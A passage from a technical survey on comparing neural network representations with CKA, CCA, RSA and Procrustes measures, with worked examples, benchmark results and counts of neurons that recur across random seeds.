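CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. This is the cosine introduced earlier, in a different form. The two tables of similarities between inputs are XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖².

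The identity connects CKA to unit matching. Up to a constant factor, YᵀX holds the covariance of every unit in one network with every unit in the other, so CKA starts from much the same table as the matching rules do. It then sums the squares of all the entries, so a table with one large entry in each row can give the same total as a table with many small ones.

CKA is invariant to rotation and to multiplying a whole layer by one constant, but not to rescaling units separately. Suppose a ReLU layer has two uncorrelated units of variance 1. Multiplying the second unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. Each unit's new activations still have a correlation of 1 with its old ones, but CKA between the old and new layers is (1 + 100)/(√2 × √10,001) = 0.71.

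Kornblith and colleagues accept this because they think scale carries information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar high-variance directions, which largely determine the distances between inputs. Those distances have proved useful in other tasks, such as transferring the style of one image to another. Kornblith and colleagues also found a consistent difference in feature scale between two kinds of sublayer in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. CKA reflected this difference, which cannot affect CCA scores. By contrast, if the distribution of initial weights favours no direction, training on rotated activations leads to the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals.

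No measure can be invariant to rotation and to separate rescaling of each axis but sensitive to other invertible linear maps. Every invertible matrix is the product of a rotation, a rescaling of the axes and a second rotation (allowing reflections), so a score unchanged by rotation and rescaling is unchanged by any invertible linear map.

### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to compare computational models with brain recordings, where nobody knows which unit of the model corresponds to which cell or voxel (a small volume in a brain scan). Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not require this correspondence. For each system, one computes the distance between the responses to every pair of n inputs, which gives n(n − 1)/2 distances, and then correlates the two systems' lists of distances.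 *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table of distances as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises.

RSA is a family of measures, because the researcher chooses both the distance and the statistic that compares the lists of distances. The choice of statistic can change the result a great deal. Suppose the pairwise distances between three inputs are 5.0, 5.1 and 9 in one network and 5.1, 5.0 and 9 in the other. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is 0.999, but Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 0.5.

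The choice of distance determines which transformations RSA is invariant to. Euclidean distances don't change under rotation, so Euclidean RSA doesn't either. Another common distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' responses across units. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* uses this distance and describes RSA as invariant to orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections), but with this distance the invariance doesn't hold in general. Reordering the units doesn't change the correlation, but rotation can, because Pearson correlation subtracts each input's average over the units and rotation can change that average. For example, a 45° rotation can turn the response (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which has no variation across units and therefore no defined correlation with any other response.

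RSA can be set up to give the same score as linear CKA. The squared Euclidean distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K = XXᵀ. Subtracting the row and column averages from the table of squared distances, then adding back the overall average, leaves −2K. Taking the cosine between the tables this produces for two networks gives linear CKA, because the factors of −2 cancel. Ordinary RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts a single average from the remaining entries, so it can rank the same networks differently than linear CKA does.

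### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one layer as close as possible to the other, by minimising ‖Y − XQ‖². The solution comes from the singular values s₁, s₂, … of XᵀY, and the smallest possible error is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σsᵢ. When the layers differ in width, columns of zeros can fill up the narrower one. Scaling both matrices to norm 1 turns the error into 2 − 2s, where

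s = Σsᵢ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

is a similarity between 0 and 1. The soft matching distance has the same form, but its search covers ways of sharing out units, whereas here it covers rotations.

The next table lists which changes leave each score the same, with correlation-based unit matching for comparison.

| Measure | Reordering | Rotation | One scale for the whole layer | Separate positive scale for each unit | Any invertible linear map |
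|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching by correlation | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace | only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA, original weights | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| RSA, correlation distance | yes | no | yes | no | no |
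| Procrustes similarity | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

### The same space in different units

In the earlier example of a 45° rotation, CKA between the two networks is 1, but no unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other. Mean CCA, Euclidean RSA and Procrustes similarity are also exactly 1.

CKA stays at 1 because the rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared correlations. If B were a copy of A, the correlation table would contain two ones and two zeros, whose squares sum to 2. After the rotation, it contains four entries of size 0.71, whose squares also sum to 2.

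With only two units, each still resembles its original, but the resemblance weakens as more units are mixed. If each unit of B is an equal mixture of k units of A, with positive or negative signs, its correlation with each of them has magnitude 1/√k, or 0.5 for four units. After a random rotation of 768 uncorrelated units of equal variance, a typical correlation between an old unit and a new one is about 0.04, and the best of the 768 candidates reaches only about 0.11. The recurrence fraction is then zero at every commonly used threshold, while all four whole-space scores remain at 1.

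### How much a shared direction counts

The measures also disagree when the units line up but some vary much more than others. Suppose each network has 100 uncorrelated units, 99 with variance 1 and one with variance 100. In one case, the networks share the 99 low-variance units exactly, and their high-variance units have nothing in common. In another, they share only the high-variance unit.

For linear CKA, the first case gives a numerator of 99 and a denominator of 99 + 100² = 10,099, so the score is about 0.01. The second gives 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99. Mean CCA is 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The remaining rows of the table can be calculated the same way. In the table, linear regression predicts each unit of one network from a weighted sum of all the units in the other network, and R² is the share of total variance that the predictions explain.

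| Measure | Weight of a shared direction with variance v | 99 small units shared | One large unit shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence fraction | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| PWCCA, original weights | √v | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear regression R² | v | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes similarity | v | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | v² | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The PWCCA row assumes that CCA returns individual units as its directions. When many canonical correlations equal 1, CCA could equally return mixtures of units, which would change the PWCCA weights. Euclidean RSA behaves like CKA here, and gives the same two values if it uses squared distances and Pearson correlation, there are many inputs, and the responses are independent and normally distributed.

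Mean CCA agrees with the recurrence fraction in this example because the units are uncorrelated and already aligned. As the rotation showed, the two disagree when the units are not aligned. CKA gives the one large unit 10,000 times the weight of a small one, so it can be 0.99 even when 99% of the units have no counterpart.

These measures are closely related, even though their scores differ. Kornblith and colleagues show that three of them are special cases of CCA with a separate penalty for each network. With no penalty, it gives the mean squared canonical correlation. An extremely large penalty on one network gives regression R², and extremely large penalties on both give linear CKA, provided the normalisation is right.

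In this example, SVCCA's truncation does little to bring it closer to CKA. The total variance is 199, and reaching 99% of it takes the large direction and 98 of the 99 small ones. SVCCA is therefore still about 0.98 or 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Truncation removes directions only if their combined variance is small, and here the small units together account for about half the variance.

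If the variance of the large unit is raised from 100 to 10,000, its direction alone holds 99.02% of the variance, so SVCCA discards everything else. The score is then 0 when the networks share only the 99 small units and 1 when they share only the large one.

The definition of the cut-off can reverse this result. The main text of *SVCCA* refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix keeps directions until they account for 99% of the summed singular values. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations, not variances, so under the appendix formula the large direction contributes 100 out of 199. SVCCA then keeps 99 directions, and the score for the first case goes from 0 back to about 0.98. A paper that reports SVCCA should state which cut-off it used and how many directions it kept.

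### Which scores imply which

Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA close enough to 1 implies a high Procrustes similarity. If the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs are nearly equal after rescaling, then the activations behind them are nearly equal after rescaling and rotation. A high regression score follows, because regression can fit any linear map, including a rotation.

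How close to 1 is close enough depends on how the variance is distributed. Let c be the CKA score, and let D = (Σv)²/Σv², which equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance and is smaller if a few dominate. Dividing Yamins and Nayebi's general bound by the total variance gives

(squared error after alignment) / (total variance) ≤ √(2r(1 − c)/D),

where r is the rank of the difference between the two similarity tables and is at most p₁ + p₂. For two layers of 768 units with evenly spread variance, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees an error of at most 20%. If the variance is concentrated enough that D is 10, the same score may guarantee nothing. With r at its maximum, the bound falls below 100% only when CKA exceeds 0.9967.

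The bound can be exact, as in the example with one large shared unit. There, CKA is 0.99, r is 198 and D is 3.9, so the bound on the error is 99.5% of the variance. The best rotation, without further rescaling, leaves an error of 198 out of 199, or 99.5%. Yamins and Nayebi also give a bound that shrinks faster as CKA approaches 1, for families of networks in which the rank is fixed and no active direction comes close to vanishing.

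CKA sums the squares of the singular values of XᵀY, while Procrustes sums the values themselves. A few strong shared directions can therefore bring CKA near 1 while Procrustes similarity stays at 0.50.

The converse fails. A perfect regression score is compatible with a CKA near zero, and Yamins and Nayebi prove it with duplicated units. Let u and v be uncorrelated with equal variance. Network A has M copies of u and one of v, and network B has one copy of u and M of v. If each set of copies divides the original unit's outgoing weight equally, both networks compute the same function. Each layer is an exact linear function of the other, but CKA is

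2M / (M² + 1),

which is 0.20 for M = 10 and tends to zero as M grows. Max-correlation matching gives 100% in both directions, since every unit has a perfect counterpart. One-to-one assignment finds 2 perfect pairs among 11 units, or 18%. In this case a low CKA shows that the networks divide their units differently among the same features.

Yamins and Nayebi propose merging duplicate units, putting the units on a common scale and removing redundant additions before computing CKA or RSA. Networks that satisfy the conditions of their two-layer theorem then score exactly 1. In a trained network, however, deciding which units are duplicates again requires a similarity threshold.

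### From a score for the space to a claim about units

As the random rotation of 768 units shows, a high score for one layer does not by itself establish that even one unit recurs. This is true of CCA, CKA, Euclidean RSA and Procrustes similarity, even when the score is 1.

Comparing two consecutive layers can reveal a rotation that can't be detected from the first layer alone, because the nonlinearity between them acts on each unit separately. Suppose the four points of the 45° example, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their rotated versions are values before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the first network has (0, 0) for both the second and the fourth input, while the second network has (0, 0) for the second and (0.71, 0) for the fourth. No linear map or constant shift can turn one point into two, and CKA drops to 0.63.

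Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about consecutive layers relies on this effect, and their result on CKA supplies its starting condition. If two networks have a linear CKA of 1 at each of two adjacent layers, measured before the nonlinearity and over all the inputs that matter for the task, then an affine map matches them exactly at both layers. Each unit that the task uses at the earlier layer then has a counterpart in the other network. CKA with a nonlinear kernel (a nonlinear measure of similarity between inputs) does not support the same step, because a score of 1 need not imply an affine map.

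Measured scores are never exactly 1, and the approximate version of the theorem contains constants that depend on the networks, so it can't be used to convert a CKA score such as 0.95 into a recurrence fraction. The theorem also doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one by one. Yamins and Nayebi find that linear agreement there does not make the coordinates match. The theorem can apply to the neurons inside the blocks.

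Low scores are more useful, at least for two of the measures. Regression sets a limit for every unit. A weighted sum of all the units in B predicts a unit of A at least as well as the best single unit of B does, so

maxⱼ r(i, j)² ≤ R²ᵢ

if the regression has no penalty and uses the same inputs as the correlations. A unit with an R² below 0.49 cannot have a counterpart with a correlation of 0.7. The share of units with an R² of at least 0.49 is therefore an upper limit on the recurrence fraction at that threshold, under any matching rule. The limit is uninformative when B has nearly as many units as there are inputs, since regression can then fit anything.

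If two layers have the same width and every unit has variance 1, the mean correlation under one-to-one matching cannot exceed the Procrustes similarity, because every reordering of units is also an orthogonal transformation.

Linear CKA sets no such limit, as the duplicated units showed, and neither does mean CCA. For example, networks A and B could each have 100 units, with every unit the sum of one shared signal with variance 9 and its own independent noise with variance 1. Every unit of A then has a correlation of 0.9 with every unit of B, so the recurrence fraction is 100% at a threshold of 0.7. But the networks share only one direction, so the first canonical correlation is close to 1, the other 99 are zero, and mean CCA is 0.01.

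## Tests in which the right answer is known

A measure's formula shows which changes leave its score the same, but not whether the score is right for two trained networks. To check that, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Two networks of the same design provide some of these cases, because their layers correspond. Researchers have created others by damaging a network, planting known features in artificial data, and comparing things that have no connection.

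### Finding the same layer in another network

If two networks differ only in their seed, the third layer of one should resemble the third layer of the other more than the second or the fourth. To test similarity measures against this expectation, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. For each layer, they recorded whether a measure gave its highest score to the corresponding layer of another network. Guessing among the nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, where guessing among the twelve sublayers would succeed about 8% of the time. The transformer results depended on where in the sublayer they took the activations.

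| Measure | Correct layer, convolutional networks | Correct layer, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 88–95% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |

The results in the first column made CKA the standard measure in the field. The results in the second column get less attention, although there every measure scores far above chance and linear CKA does not generally outperform the others.

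Layer width probably explains much of the difference. If every position in the image counts as a separate unit, the first layer of the convolutional network has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 units and the last convolutional layer has 2,304. For pure noise, the mean squared canonical correlation is roughly the width of the wider layer divided by the number of inputs. With 50,000 training images, that is 0.33 for any comparison with the first layer but only 0.05 between the last two convolutional layers. CCA therefore gives wide layers higher scores whether or not they correspond. The transformer's layers all have the same width, so none of them has this advantage.

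Normalisation matters as well. The numerator of linear CKA, used alone, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time.

The test depends only on the order of the scores. A measure that gave corresponding layers 0.31 and all others 0.30 would score 100%, so CKA's 99.3% accuracy doesn't show that two layers with a CKA of 0.9 have 90% of anything in common.

### Ignoring the seed and registering damage

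In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked that a measure be both specific and sensitive. To be specific, it should give a small distance between networks that differ only in seed, and to be sensitive, it should give a large distance once a layer has lost information that matters.

One test of specificity used five pairs of BERT language models (12 layers of 768 units), with the models in each pair trained from different seeds. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than to layers 4 and 10 of their own models. Procrustes distance fell between these two measures, distinguishing layers within a model once they were four or five layers apart.

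To test sensitivity, they deleted directions from a layer of BERT, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained a linear classifier on what remained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The classifier was 80% accurate on the intact last layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the deletions as detectable once the distance between the reduced layer and the intact one exceeded the distance between two seeds under the same measure.

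| Measure | Directions deleted before the damage was detectable | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of directions until only about 23 of the 768 were left. This is expected of a measure that weights a shared direction by the square of its variance.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a graded one. They took a collection of layers, chose the one that performed best on some task as a reference, and ranked the others by how far their performance fell below it. A good measure should rank the layers similarly by their distance from the reference. The table gives the correlations between the two rankings for language models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

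| What varied | Performance on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
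| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes had the best average, 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, because it scored at or near the top on every task. The margins are small, though, and a different mix of tasks could change the order.

The fourth row undermines the specificity test. It comes from 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned from a different seed. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary sentences but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on misleading ones. PWCCA and Procrustes tracked these differences better than CKA did, even though Ding and colleagues computed all the distances from ordinary sentences. Some of the distance between seeds that had looked like a fault in PWCCA therefore reflected real differences in behaviour. This means we can't assume that the right answer for two networks trained from different seeds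 is "the same".

No measure did well in the last two rows, where the models also differed in their pretraining seed. The same was true for 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, where the rank correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

*ReSi* (2024), a larger benchmark, compared the scores of over 20 similarity measures with differences in accuracy, individual predictions and predicted probabilities. Klabunde and colleagues report that none was consistently best.

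*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* used model family as the known answer. It compared 35 vision models, all trained on the same image collection, and tested whether a measure gives higher scores to models with the same kind of architecture and training than to models from different families. The gap between the two average scores, divided by the typical spread, was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for linear CKA and 3.59 for soft matching. Linear regression separated the families less well, presumably because a flexible fit can make unlike networks look alike. Soft matching, which depends on individual units, did almost as well as RSA and linear CKA, which do not. But differences between families are larger than those between seeds, and so easier to find.

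### Moving CKA without changing what the network does

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, began with two identical copies of a layer's activations, so that CKA was exactly 1. In one copy they moved a share ρ of the inputs a distance c in a single direction. They proved that as c grows, linear CKA approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D,

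where m is the average activation vector of the moved inputs before the move, x runs over all the inputs, and D is the effective number of directions, as defined earlier.

Moving a single input is enough to bring CKA almost to zero. With 10,000 inputs, a D of 100 and a moved input of typical size, the limit is (1/9,999) × 1 × 10, or about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved. If the layer has 100 units and the move runs along one of them, the other 99 still have perfect counterparts, so the recurrence fraction is 99% despite the near-zero CKA.

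In the second case, the inputs fall into two equal classes, the activations have 20 directions of equal variance, and one of those directions separates the classes. Moving one class far away, parallel to the boundary between them, lowers CKA between the original and altered activations to 0.22, but the same linear classifier still separates the classes with the same margin. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move, the move does not change that layer's output either.

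Davari and colleagues also built an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA in trained networks while keeping their outputs nearly constant. Klabunde and colleagues report that the procedure could give several layers CKA scores chosen in advance.

These manipulations are deliberate, and training may not produce anything so extreme, but outliers do occur in practice. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the high CKA among the late layers of very large networks to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics. Procrustes similarity is also sensitive to outliers, falling to about 0.01 in the example with one moved input. Mean CCA would stay at about 0.99 in that example, and RSA with rank correlation would hardly change because only 9,999 of nearly 50 million distances involve the moved input. A simple precaution is to recompute the score without the inputs that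 have the largest activations.

### The best match among unrelated directions

The chance level of a best match depends on the number of candidates and the number of dimensions. For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The largest of m such cosines is on average about

z(m) / √d,

where z(m) is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.3 for 64 draws and 4.0 for 16,384. The expected best cosine is therefore about 0.3 among 64 random directions in 64 dimensions, and about 0.14 among 16,384 in 768 dimensions. The second search has 256 times as many candidates but a lower chance level, because the number of dimensions matters much more.

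Liu derived such a chance level for the mean of the best cosines between two SAE dictionaries in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The prediction was within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, with 128 dimensions, SAEs from different seeds eventually reached a mean of 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level of 0.30. In Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024 dimensions, they reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

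Pythia's higher multiple of chance doesn't mean a closer match, because its chance level is lower. For dictionaries of 1,000 to 10,000 latents in 1,024 dimensions, chance is 0.10 to 0.12, so 4.3 to 4.7 times chance is a mean cosine of roughly 0.45 to 0.55. In the small transformer, chance is 0.30, so even identical dictionaries could not exceed 3.3 times chance. A fairer comparison divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.73 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.61 for the small transformer and around 0.4 to 0.5 for Pythia.

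Liu also found that the reconstruction error in the small transformer had stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports the same pattern. In short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction could look converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement between the latents' activations lagged behind. A low recurrence fraction may therefore mean only that training ended too early, even when reconstruction is good.

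High agreement can also come from the training procedure rather than from anything the SAEs have learned. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, the restarts made the mean best cosine jump to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts.

For correlations between activations, the number of inputs replaces the number of dimensions in the formula, but this works only if the activations are roughly normal, and those of sparse latents are not. If each latent is active on 5 of 10,000 inputs, always at the same strength, the formula predicts that the highest correlation arising by chance among 16,384 unrelated candidates will be 0.04. But about 41 of those candidates will share one active input with any given latent, which is enough to produce a correlation of 0.2. Simulated or shuffled data with the same sparsity give a safer baseline than the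 formula does. The baseline must also use the study's own matching rule, since a one-to-one assignment can't give every unit the match with its highest chance correlation.

### Features planted in advance

Artificial data allow a more direct check. A researcher chooses a set of directions, mixes a few of them to make each activation vector, trains an SAE on these vectors, and counts how many of the original directions the SAE found.

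Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered 9% of the true features. The number recovered also depends on the similarity threshold. If the best match for every true feature had a cosine similarity of 0.75 (an angle of 41°), all the features would count as recovered at the customary threshold of 0.7 and none at 0.95.

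Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data with planted features to test a score for agreement between seeds. They match the dictionaries of two SAEs and average the similarity of the matched pairs, which does not require knowing the true features. The score tracked how well the SAEs had recovered the planted features. This is encouraging because the true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers can compute only the agreement between seeds. However, two SAEs can also agree on a wrong direction if they make the same mistake, such as merging two features that usually occur together.

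### When inputs are few relative to units

Whole-space measures also have a chance level above zero. For linear CKA, it comes from the diagonal of the table of similarities between inputs, where each input is compared with itself. Those entries are always large and positive in both networks, so the two tables are somewhat similar even if their other entries are unrelated.

With p uncorrelated units of variance 1 and n inputs, a diagonal entry is about p, while the other entries are typically about √p, with random signs. The squares of the n diagonal entries add up to np², and those of the rest to about n²p. The diagonal's share of the total, which is also the expected CKA between two unrelated layers, is

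np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p).

For 768 units, this gives 0.5 with 768 inputs, 0.09 with 7,680 and 0.008 with 100,000. If the variance is concentrated in a few directions, the effective number of directions, D, replaces p. Unrelated layers with a D of 10 would score about 0.01 on 1,000 inputs, so the bias in trained networks can be much smaller than their width suggests.

The debiased estimator sets the diagonals to zero. Let K and L be the two similarity tables, K₀ and L₀ the same tables with zeros on the diagonal, and S(M) the sum of all entries of a table M. *MIRCID* (2026), a paper on modelling how drugs work, writes the corrected numerator as

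h(K, L) = [tr(K₀L₀) + S(K₀)S(L₀)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(K₀L₀)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where tr(K₀L₀) multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The other two terms do the centring that ordinary CKA does by subtracting averages. Debiased CKA is then h(K, L)/√(h(K, K)h(L, L)). It can be slightly negative, as it should be if its average for unrelated layers is to be zero.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested debiased CKA on 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units by pairing each input's activations in one layer with a different input's activations in the other. Debiased CKA was at most 0.00054, whereas ordinary CKA would be between 0.04 and 0.08 for evenly spread noise of those widths.

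*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) identifies the comparison of a neuron with itself as a second source of upward bias. This bias requires another correction when the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population, as they normally are in brain recordings. In an artificial layer, a researcher can usually record all the units. The paper also proposes a distance whose square has an unbiased estimator. Debiased CKA isn't exactly unbiased, because it is a ratio of estimates.

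### Shuffled inputs as a zero point

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a correction that works for any measure. It shuffles the order of the inputs in one network, which destroys the correspondence but leaves each network's activations otherwise the same, and recomputes the score 200 times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

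(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, and 0.56 if τ is 0.1. For CKA, the results closely match those of the debiased estimator.

Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which rises with the number of layers even for pure noise. The same procedure can correct for this by applying each shuffle to all layers at once and using the highest score from each shuffle to form the baseline. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score still leaves some of the inflation.

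The correction greatly weakened some of the evidence for a well-known claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. The original analysis used 1,024 images with captions and layers with up to eight times as many units. At that ratio, the formula above gives a CKA of 0.89 for evenly spread noise. Calibration reduced the correlation between a model pair's linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on the overlap between two networks' ten nearest neighbours for each input. That measure's chance level is 10/1,023, about 0.01, regardless of layer width.

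Networks that differ only in seed have the same width and depth, so on a fixed set of inputs this bias affects all pairs about equally. It becomes a problem when researchers test whether wider or deeper networks agree more across seeds. Shuffling is also a weak control, because two networks that receive the same images will share something even before training. Some studies therefore also use randomly initialised networks as a control.

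### Noise and the amount of training data

The number of inputs in a comparison affects the estimate, while the number of training examples affects the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied a case where theory gives the right answer. Two linear networks with one hidden layer learn the same linear rule from separate training sets with noisy labels. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and R the signal-to-noise ratio. The correlation between what the two networks have learned is

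R / (R + 1/(α − 1)) for α above 1, and αR / (R + 1/(1 − α)) for α below 1.

With R = 1, the correlation is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to zero at α = 1, then rises to 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.8 at α = 5. At α = 1, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise, so each network's solution depends heavily on its own noise. Raising R to 10 increases the correlation at α = 2 to 0.91.

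Simulations agreed with the theory. Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real data. Alignment rose steadily as noise fell but dipped at intermediate amounts of training data. They measured how well closeness in one network predicts closeness in the other, so these results don't show how much CKA would change. The networks also trained on different examples, a larger change than a new seed alone. Still, two studies using identical criteria could report different recurrence for similar networks because one trained on more or cleaner data.

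### When the measure matters less than the inputs

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that researchers worry too much about the choice of measure. They take their known answer from phonetics, where each vowel has a position on a two-dimensional map given by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Standard signal processing can recover these resonances from a recording. They compared this map with the arrangement of the same vowels in 27 representations, across 15 languages. The representations included trained speech models, sound features that involve no learning, randomly initialised networks and an image model.

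RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. All three also put pretrained speech and audio models ahead of the unlearned features, by 7% to 9% of the distance from an untrained network to a perfect match, so the choice of measure hardly mattered on this question.

Much of that agreement came from easy cases, namely the randomly initialised networks and the image model. Without them, 16 representations remained, and the rank correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. For English alone, the correlation between RSA and Procrustes was only 0.64. Networks that differ only in seed include no such obvious outliers, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well measures would agree on which seeds are most alike.

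A measure's name also doesn't specify every choice, such as which distance RSA uses or, when two spaces differ in width, how many dimensions Procrustes compares them in. Switching between two distance conventions reversed the conclusion in four of five configurations, with reversals in both directions. Two studies that both report RSA can therefore disagree more than a study using RSA and one using CKA.

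The choice of inputs had the largest effect. When Khaous and Wisniewski drew random sets of five English vowels, the lead of the pretrained models was only 0.0545, but it differed between two sets by 0.146 on average. Using more vowels hardly changed the average lead. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the average score of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and that of the six strongest by 0.03, so coarse categories made weak representations look better than they were. Rankings were more stable than scores. The correlation between rankings from two random sets was 0.93 with 14 vowels per set, but only 0.54 with five.

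Theory supports this. Yamins and Nayebi show that if the inputs are a random sample from the task, the error in CKA shrinks as the sample grows. But if some kinds of input are over-represented, CKA converges to a different value, and adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't correct it.

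## Counts of recurring neurons in image and language models

The published fraction of individual neurons that recur across random seeds ranges from 83% in the first layer of an image classifier to about 1% in a language model. Both figures use Pearson correlation with a threshold of 0.5, but the language-model calculation also subtracts a baseline, allows counterparts in any layer and averages over four other seeds. The networks also have little in common.

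### Four image classifiers

The 83% comes from an early count by Li and colleagues in 2015. Their four networks are variants of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that begins with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Each unit in these layers is a filter that the network applies at many positions in the image, 55 × 55 in conv1 and 13 × 13 in conv3 to conv5. Li and colleagues treat every position as a separate input when they compute correlations, so two filters match only if they respond at the same places in the same images.

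Li and colleagues report the share of filters in the first network that have no match above 0.5 in the second. The recurrence fraction is one minus that share. They did not subtract a baseline.

| Layer | Filters | No match above 0.5 | Recurrence fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 83% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 63% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 37% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 8% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 25% |

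The matching rule behind these figures isn't entirely clear. Taken literally, having no match above 0.5 means that a neuron's highest correlation is no more than 0.5, which implies max-correlation matching. But the surrounding passage is about one-to-one matches. If the figures come from one-to-one assignment, the fraction of neurons with a match above 0.5 would be at least as high under max-correlation matching.

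The two rules mostly agree on well-matched filters. The average correlation is lowest in conv4 under both, so that result doesn't depend on the choice of rule. The number of candidates doesn't explain it either, because conv3 has just as many filters.

The figures come from one of the six possible pairs among the four networks. In conv4, 8% is only about 31 filters, so another pair could easily have given a somewhat different number.

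To check whether correlation was missing some matches, Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

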